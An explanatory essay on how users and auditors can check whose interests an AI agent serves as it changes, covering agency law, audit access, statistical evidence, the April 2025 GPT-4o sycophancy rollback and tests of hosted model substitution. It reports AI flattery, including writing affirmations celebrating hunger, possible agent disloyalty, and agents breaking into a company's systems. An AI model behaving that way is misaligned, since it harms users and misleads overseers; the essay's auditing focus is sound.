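# What users can verify about AI systems that change themselves

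## What a user would need to know, and what evidence can show it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions for someone. It sends an email or places an order, whereas a plain chatbot would only draft the email for a person to send. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent should act is its principal, and the company that trains, hosts or sells it is its provider. The principal's and provider's interests differ at least some of the time, and the provider can change the agent at any time. Some agents can also change themselves. A user who wants to know whose interests an agent serves therefore has to check, and may have to check again after each change.

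Take a self-employed bookkeeper whose assistant reads her email, answers routine messages, pays recurring bills and reorders office supplies. Last month she checked its work closely and found nothing wrong. Since then the provider has put a newer model behind it, the assistant has added several pages to its notes about her, and it has written itself a rule about which shops to try first. This week it bought printer toner from a shop she had never used, at a price that looked normal. She would like to know whether it still works for her. That breaks down into four questions:

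- Which system is running? The product name on her screen does not settle which model answers, what instructions the provider places ahead of her messages, or which tools the assistant can reach.
- What is its optimisation target, the quantity that training or selection pushed it to increase? A provider could sell an assistant as a way to save money and train it on completed purchases.
- How does it behave in her situations, with her suppliers and her inbox?
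- Do earlier answers to these questions survive a change?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. She could learn exactly which model is running and still not know what its training rewarded. She could read an honest account of the training and not know what the assistant does with an ambiguous invoice, because a system can meet situations its designers never thought of. And she could have watched it handle a hundred invoices well last month and still know little about how it handles this one.

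### Instructions, preferences and interests

"Works for her" can mean that the assistant follows the user's instructions, satisfies her preferences, or serves her interests. She told the assistant to reorder toner when it runs low, and it did, so it followed her instruction. The toner came the next day, and she has always picked next-day delivery when asked, so the order also satisfied a preference she had expressed. Whether it served her interests depends on things she may never have checked, such as what other shops charged, whether a compatible cartridge would have worked, and whether she prints enough to need one.

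Lawyers have long dealt with this gap in human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of delegation and the common law of agency to AI, using the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, which customers to target or how to market to them, so any agent that carries it out has to use discretion. American agency law asks a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants. A principal's preferences can also differ from their interests. Kolt notes that legal scholars have discussed whether an agent may disregard a principal's known preferences when they make no difference to the principal's economic interests.

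Besides obedience, the law imposes a duty of loyalty. It bars an agent from profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for its own or anyone else's purposes. The toner order could follow the instruction exactly and still breach this duty if the shop paid the provider for the sale, a conflict of interest that researchers can test for directly. This could happen even if the assistant had no selfish motives. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, but notes that for-profit companies build the most advanced ones, and that an agent could use a client's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry in *Visibility into AI Agents*, that agents could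 subtly benefit their developers in the way large online platforms favour their own products.

The three standards also need different evidence. To check whether the assistant followed an instruction, the bookkeeper compares the order with what she asked for. Her past choices and ratings are evidence of her preferences, but they record only what she approved of given what she saw. Her interests depend partly on options she never saw, which user-facing evidence (outputs, visible reasoning, activity logs, settings and the provider's published statements) covers poorly. She can't settle the matter by asking the assistant, because its answer is another output and, as Kolt says, whether agents accurately report what they "know" is an open scientific question.

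### Who changes the system, and what changes

The bookkeeper's assistant can change in three ways. The provider can retrain or replace the model, edit the hidden instructions or connect a new tool. The system can adapt to the bookkeeper by storing her choices and corrections. It can also rewrite parts of itself, as assistants that edit their own files already do. Self-modification means any change a system makes to its own weights, memory, instructions, tools or code that affects its later behaviour. This definition leaves little distinction between adapting and rewriting, because even a saved note about her favourite supplier is a self-modification if it affects the next order.

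She can see more of some parts than others. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs, and she would learn nothing from reading a few billion of them, even if the provider released them. Memory holds notes and past conversations. Instructions are text that the model receives before her request, some written by her and some by the provider. Tools are outside services the assistant can call, such as a payment system or a shop's ordering page. Code connects the other parts and controls, for instance, whether a purchase waits for her approval. Depending on the product, she may be able to open the memory file and her own instructions, but probably little else.

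Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put nearly the same list into a formula. They describe an agent system Π by its architecture, its models, its context (prompts and memory) and its tools, and they write one step of self-evolution as

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Here τ is the record of what the agent just did, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the system afterwards. To count as self-evolution, a change must come from the agent's own experience and persist, so a one-off response to an instruction does not count. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides the field in much the same way, into changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow.

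For the bookkeeper, the most important symbol is r, the feedback. Suppose two copies of her assistant start out identical and use the same update rule f, but one gets her ratings as feedback and the other gets completed sales. After enough steps, they could be quite different. Gao and colleagues define the aim as maximising total utility over a series of tasks, but their formula doesn't specify whose utility. They also describe full self-evolution without human intervention as an aspiration, not yet the norm. In most systems, then, somebody still chooses the feedback, and an investigator can at least ask who that is.

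Changing any one part can matter as much as changing the model. Chan and colleagues note that two agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools, and can behave differently when given different prompts. They add that tests before release miss whatever users and companies attach afterwards. A finding about the model therefore doesn't establish how the bookkeeper's assistant will behave.

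### Levels of access

An audit is a structured investigation of a system by someone other than the team that built it. How much the investigator can learn depends partly on the access the provider gives them. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI. Black-box access lets an investigator only send inputs and read outputs, through a chat window or a programming interface (API) that allows software to send requests in bulk. White-box access lets them read or alter a model's weights and internal activity. The paper also uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

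| Access | What the investigator gets | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | The finished product, as the user meets it | Realistic tasks, a few at a time |
| Programming interface | Automated queries, sometimes with the probabilities of each word | Large test sets, repeated trials, automated searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the ability to retrain | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, retraining that brings out dormant abilities |
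| Documents and training data | Methods, code, data, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on what the provider rewarded and how it built the system |

One advantage of the chat window over the programming interface is that it lets users test the product they actually have, with its memory and hidden instructions. The programming interface may give access only to the bare model.

Black-box testing is necessary but leaves a lot out, though researchers differ on how much it can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and shows how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but call them inadequate for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess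 which ones matter, and they miss failures outside those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

How much access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how deep into a model they could look. For estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than extra access. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. For spotting lies by four language models, the crucial improvement came from looking past the outputs to the first level of access to the model's hidden layers. Still deeper access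 did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on. The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built, with known right answers, so the ranking is a guide and may not carry over to a commercial assistant.

The most direct evidence of a system's optimisation target is in documents and training data. White-box access typically excludes training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, so an auditor who has every weight may still have to infer what the training rewarded.

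*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders' access to the leading companies' systems still depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at the programming interface. Even a serious incident may not change that. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An ordinary user has less leverage than these researchers had.

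### How much a clean record proves

Her own evidence is mostly a run of actions with nothing visibly wrong, which gives only a rough limit on how often the assistant fails. Suppose it fails with the same probability p on every action, independently each time. The chance of n clean actions in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. With 300 clean actions, that limit is 1%. An assistant that fails once in a hundred actions would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing 300 clean ones in a row. The record is therefore compatible with 10 failures in the next 1,000 actions, and one of those could be a large payment to the wrong account.

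Medicine uses this rule for side effects that no trial participant has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, says that zero events do not show the absence of harm, and that readers should check how thorough the detection was and how many patients the researchers followed for how long. The bookkeeper's 300 clean actions bound the true failure rate at 2% if she would notice only half of all failures, and at 10% if she would notice one in ten. The rule also applies to subgroups, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it that way for age and sex. If only 30 of the 300 actions were purchases, where she most suspects a conflict, the bound for purchases is about 10%.

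Independence is also a strong assumption. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce seriously misplaced confidence. For example, if the assistant misdirects orders only while some shop is running a promotion, 300 actions from a month without promotions are closer to one observation than to 300.

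Once failures appear, 3/n no longer applies, and a tester may care more about the chance of a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on that chance that stays valid however long testing continues, so a tester can stop as soon as the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The simplest form of the method requires test inputs drawn independently from a single distribution, and an ordinary user's month of errands doesn't meet that requirement.

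Knowing an assistant's failure rate still doesn't tell the bookkeeper whether it is loyal. Here, an assistant is loyal if its choices track her interests, and disloyal if some of them favour another party. If a loyal assistant looks good to her in 99% of interactions and a disloyal one in 97%, each good-looking interaction multiplies the odds of loyalty by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, provided the interactions are independent. A hundred in a row multiply the odds by about 7.7, which would take her from even odds to about 88% confidence that the assistant is loyal. One bad-looking interaction would divide the odds by three.

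Now suppose the disloyal assistant acts against her interests only where she cannot see it, say by choosing the higher of two normal-looking prices. It then looks good 99% of the time, just as a loyal one does. The ratio is 0.99/0.99, or 1, so no number of good interactions changes the odds that her assistant is loyal. She can get better evidence by comparing its purchases with other shops' prices. If a loyal assistant finds the best offer 90% of the time and a disloyal one 60%, ten purchases that all turn out to be the best offer multiply those odds by about 58.

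### What a change does to the record

Both calculations treat the record as the output of one unchanging system. The expression (1 − p)^n uses the same p for every action, and the 99% and 97% describe a particular assistant. If an update arrives after action 200, only the last 100 clean actions bear directly on the new version, and the bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 3%. Frequent changes therefore limit how low a bound she can establish. At 20 actions a day, an assistant that changes monthly takes about 600 actions per version, which gives a bound of 0.5% at best. If it changes weekly, she gets 140 actions and a bound of about 2%. If every daily note to itself counts as a new version, she gets 20 actions and, even if all are clean, a bound of about 14%.

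Counting every note that way is surely too strict, since correcting a delivery address is unlikely to make a loyal assistant disloyal. But telling harmless and harmful changes apart requires evidence about the change, and a clean record from before it provides none. The same problem affects her estimate of the odds that the system is loyal. If she is 88% confident and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the update made a loyal system disloyal, her confidence falls to about 71% before the new version has done anything.

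A change in memory alone can alter how much risk a clean test record rules out, even if the model is no more capable at any single step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In one example, testers start the agent ten times at each of four steps, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, that record supports a completion risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence, for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. An update that lets an agent save its progress could move it from the first situation to the second. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared starting points, which the tests do not check.

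Evidence from before a change can sometimes support claims about the system after it, but only with further assumptions. Reliability engineers use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor commits only to the beliefs they can justify and takes the worst case consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that applied this method when a new system replaces an old one, or when an old system moves to a new environment. Later studies of self-driving cars, reviewed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), use safe driving before a software change as evidence of safety after it, assuming that the change was an improvement. A car maker may have engineering evidence for that assumption. The bookkeeper would need some reason to think that the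 update was an improvement for her and not only for the provider, and her own records cannot supply it. A frozen copy, saved before the change, would let someone run the same tasks on the old and new assistants and compare the results, but a user of a hosted product seldom has one.

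## User approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did have an earlier version to return to when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. Users complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote, and the company began withdrawing it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the update and as evidence that it was ready for release. If approval is a poor guide to the bookkeeper's interests, the model's training, the provider's tests and her own good impression can all go wrong at the same time.

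### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short, and a thread on the company's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates it to April 29. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with much more detail, including this timetable:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI started sending the update to ChatGPT users.
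- Friday, April 25: the rollout finished.
- Saturday and Sunday: staff watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they edited the hidden instructions, or system prompt, to soften the effect.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had little information about the update at release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). OpenAI published no new benchmark scores, and this version was not yet available through the API, so outside researchers could test it only through the chat window. The Decoder, a technology news site, found no official changelog, though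 OpenAI mentioned changes to how the model saves memories. Altman conceded that the model still "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters users excessively.

One user complained in a forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. A newsletter article, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, describes a more worrying case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI said the fault included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

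### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

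Before release, OpenAI ran the new model through fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user data, a decision it later called wrong.

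The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, which had also been used to train the model. If a model has learned to earn approval by flattering people, the flattery will count as an improvement in a test that measures approval.

### How approval can reward flattery

In the stage of training that matters here, a model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when the scores come from human preferences. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

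People first compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_a − r_b)))

Training then shifts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the original model gave answer y to prompt x with probability π_base(y | x), an ideally trained one gives it with a probability proportional to

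π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, and that all answers of the same kind get the same score. The gap in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. With β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 39%. With β = 5, it reaches 76%, so a mild preference for agreement among raters can produce a model that agrees most of the time. If raters had instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement to about 5%.

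Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreeing with the user over correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

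This supports the general mechanism but can't confirm that it explains the April update. The reward models were not OpenAI's, the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and OpenAI's posts don't include the formula that turned clicks into rewards. Still, thumbs ratings look riskier than most preference data because the ChatGPT users who give them also wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is strongest in this situation, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that shares it.

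A change that looks fine by itself could also change which response scores higher. Suppose the main reward signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement one point above a correction. With 60% of the weight on the main signal, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. With 40%, it scores 0.2 points lower, even though the raters' opinions and the two signals are the same.

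### What users could find out for themselves

Users could notice that ChatGPT's tone had changed without inside information. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how users detect sycophancy, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users gave the chatbot business ideas they knew were bad and saw it endorse them. Some pretended to be a different person, or put the same question to a rival chatbot. Others noticed that it reversed its answer when they rephrased the question. These are sensible black-box tests, and the bookkeeper could run any of them in an evening.

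Tracking versions from memory works less well. One commenter recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable. If the commenter meant April 2025, this is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. According to OpenAI, the April release was the sycophantic one, and an older, more balanced version was back in place by the start of May. Without saved answers from both periods, neither the commenter nor readers can check this recollection.

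Users could learn why the tone had changed only from OpenAI. Chatting with the model would not have revealed the new thumbs signal, the clean offline tests or the testers' doubts. In its first post, the company said little more than that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The blogger Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second one, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. Parts of the second post are credible because they embarrass the company, notably the admission that it released the model despite its testers' unease. Its explanation of what caused the change is weaker evidence, because OpenAI itself called it an early assessment and an outsider would need the reward signals, their weights and versions of the model trained without each change to test it.

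### Whether people recognise flattery as a problem

The April update's flattery was so crude it became a joke, so we can learn little from it about more ordinary flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on ordinary flattery, two of which had appeared in an October 2025 preprint.

They first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. In one example, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their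 rubbish home, while GPT-4o commended the person's intention to clean up.

In the experiments, participants got either sycophantic replies, which endorsed the user's behaviour, or replies that disapproved of it. The percentages below compare the first group with the second.

| Participants | What they did | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
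| 804 | Imagined being in a conflict and read one reply, either warm or machine-like in style | +62% | −28% |
| 801 | Did the same, with a label saying that the reply came from a human or from an AI | +43% | −21% |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a disapproving reply and in 50% after a sycophantic one. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more in both the warm-or-neutral experiment and the live chats, and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

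This is the most direct evidence that what users approve of can differ from what is in their interests, but it has two weaknesses. The experiments compared flattering replies with replies that disapproved of the user, so they don't show how either compares with a neutral answer. In the live chats, people described their own conflicts and there was no community verdict on who was at fault, so some of those who felt less need to apologise may have been right.

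In a later set of studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a version of GPT-4o instructed to affirm users with a neutral version stripped of affirming language. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the criticism, although the studies measured different outcomes. The longest study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version were then slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral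 one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people and their emotional well-being was no different.

The same researchers let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective. So at least some users can tell comfort from good advice and still choose comfort.

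When a task has a right answer, researchers can measure the harm from an agreeable chatbot without relying on moral judgments. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. They used a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and relied more often on unhelpful advice. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The size of the effect is uncertain with only 24 participants, but the task is close to the bookkeeper's situation, since she also asks for help with things she doesn't fully understand.

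The researchers had built the two chatbots to behave alike except when a student held a false belief, which may explain why so few students noticed anything. The Reddit users mostly noticed style, such as gushing openings, superlatives and eager offers at the end. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied style, the reply's endorsement swayed people's judgment, and a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to the effect. A provider could therefore remove the embarrassing praise, and with it most of the complaints, but leave the harmful agreement in place.

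Telling people about the problem doesn't seem to protect them much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 2,610 participants the same sycophantic chatbot but varied the banner above the chat. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. One warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the warning did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The margins of error allow for a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, but a user who has read the warning and feels sceptical may still be nearly as easy to sway.

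Whenever flattery pleases people more often than honesty does, a satisfying conversation is evidence that the bookkeeper's assistant is not honest. As an invented example, suppose an honest assistant satisfies her in 80% of conversations and a sycophantic one in 88%. Each satisfying conversation then multiplies the odds that hers is honest by 0.80/0.88, or about 0.91. If she starts at a 50% chance that it is honest, twenty satisfying conversations in a row should lower that to about 13%.

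### What approval is still good for

The ratings are still worth keeping. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is easy to believe, because users know whether an answer made sense to them, whether it addressed their question and whether the code they asked for ran. In these cases, a rating comes close to directly measuring whether the answer served the user's interests. Shapira and colleagues' results also suggest that ratings are useful, since the reward models they tested favoured the correction on most prompts.

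Users also caught the problem with the April update within days, after the offline tests and the A/B test had missed it. The favourable A/B result is compatible with the public outcry because an A/B test mostly measures averages, whereas complaints come from people annoyed enough to write. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in a thousand had noticed the change and minded, that would have been half a million people. OpenAI learned something from public complaints with examples attached that it had not learned from click totals.

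Some people want affirmation and may be right to want it. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it, and they argue that eliminating it entirely may be misguided. When someone wants comfort after a bad day, giving it satisfies their preference and may also serve their interests. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users who felt understood by the chatbot gained none of the wider benefits that support from other people usually brings, such as feeling better understood by those around them or becoming more intellectually humble.

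User approval is therefore most useful when users can see and judge the result, and least useful when the answer concerns their own conduct or a mistake they don't know they are making. A provider that trains on approval or engagement uses both kinds of feedback unless it finds a way to tell them apart.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its second post, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The first post had promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose between several default personalities. Offering that choice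 may do little about sycophancy, since many people in the choice experiment picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives.

Outsiders can check the promise about announcements most easily. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant, a later ChatGPT model, to make its responses easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation, with fewer bullet points. The update applied to both ChatGPT and the API. This is more information than users got in April 2025, but the entry lists no known limitations of the new style, gives no sycophancy score and doesn't mention what feedback went into training.

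It is still unclear whether current models flatter less. Some Reddit users in late 2025 complained that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything, but people who post about flattery are not a representative sample. Cheng and colleagues measured 11 models, including GPT-4o, that all predate the paper's publication in March 2026, so the results can't show how newer models behave. The later experiments with warning labels and repeated conversations used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to be sycophantic, so they measure how flattery affects people, not how common it is. In August 2026, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) still described users as unlikely to notice sycophancy. ChatGPT users can't compare today's models with the April 2025 update by asking both the same questions, because they lost access to the update when OpenAI withdrew it.

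## Checking which model a hosted service is running

A user can keep a frozen copy of a model if its developer publishes the weights, as Meta does with its Llama models. But running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many customers rent access from a hosting company. They choose a model by name and get text back through an API. The host could save money by quietly running a smaller model, or by quantising the advertised one, which means rounding its weights so they take up less memory. Either could make the answers worse, and a customer couldn't tell from any single answer.

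The customer can compare the service with the published weights, but ChatGPT users had nothing to compare theirs with. The bookkeeper's question about which system is running is therefore easiest to answer in this setting.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical one. A tester sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the published weights, collects several answers from each, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Several answers are needed because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

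Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, which the two systems give with these probabilities:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted copy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Hosted service | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.36, and one answer from each with probability 0.38. If the systems were identical, all three numbers would be the same. The test combines them into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

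MMD = 0.46 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.06

In practice, a tester has only samples, and two samples from the same model will differ a little. To see whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools all the answers, shuffles them into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If the tester has 10 answers from each system in the proportions above, about 71% of shuffles give a gap at least as large, so the result is no evidence of a difference. With 100 answers from each in the same proportions, only about 1% of shuffles do.

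Real answers are longer, and two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues used a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Their kernel counts the positions where both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation (rounding the model's weights) and watermarking (adding hidden marks that identify text as machine-made). It was much less effective at detecting the mildest rounding, from 32 bits per weight to 16.

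They then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by one host. Nine companies ran the endpoints in the summer of 2024, and each endpoint was supposed to serve one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, including every one from Perplexity. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

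A failed test doesn't show what caused the difference, or that the host meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't show that the service is worse, since on coding tasks the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, which is that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers released their code and data so that others can repeat the tests.

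### Hosts that try to avoid detection

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a dishonest host could evade such tests. The host could send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. In the toy example, if the service altered its answers to only 20% of requests, the distance would fall from 0.06 to 0.0024, because it shrinks with the square of the share. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from a quantised Llama model, the MMD test did no better than chance. For smaller models, it rarely detected quantisation even without mixing, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported.

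A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Simpler checks failed even without such tricks:

- Classifiers trained to tell quantised models' text from the originals' were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.
- Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad exam benchmark and its quantised version scored 77.8%.
- Models asked to identify themselves gave a family name at best. They stated their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama made the family name unreliable too.
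- With randomness turned off, the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An exact comparison would therefore fail honest hosts as well.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, offers a way to detect partial substitution. It scores each answer separately, by how surprising the advertised model would find it:

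z = (surprise of the answer − surprise expected from the model) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, while an answer from another model may contain words the advertised one would rarely choose. Honest hosts also use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers, so the tester first finds the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at which the scores balance around zero. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3. The host fails if it has more of these than the genuine model produces under a range of ordinary settings.

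The company tested 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and request settings, with the substitute answering 10% of requests. With 200 requests per audit, its method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of them. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 7% of audits. Each audit cost under $0.16 in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics processor time. The method almost entirely missed one substitute, an older Qwen model of the same size as the advertised one, run on its developer's own platform. With typical user settings, it never detected this model when the model answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when the model answered 25%. The older tests, including model equality testing, detected none of the 10% mixtures they were tried on, but the company had adapted them itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.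 *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sets the harder task of estimating what share of the answers comes from a substitute and identifying the substitute.

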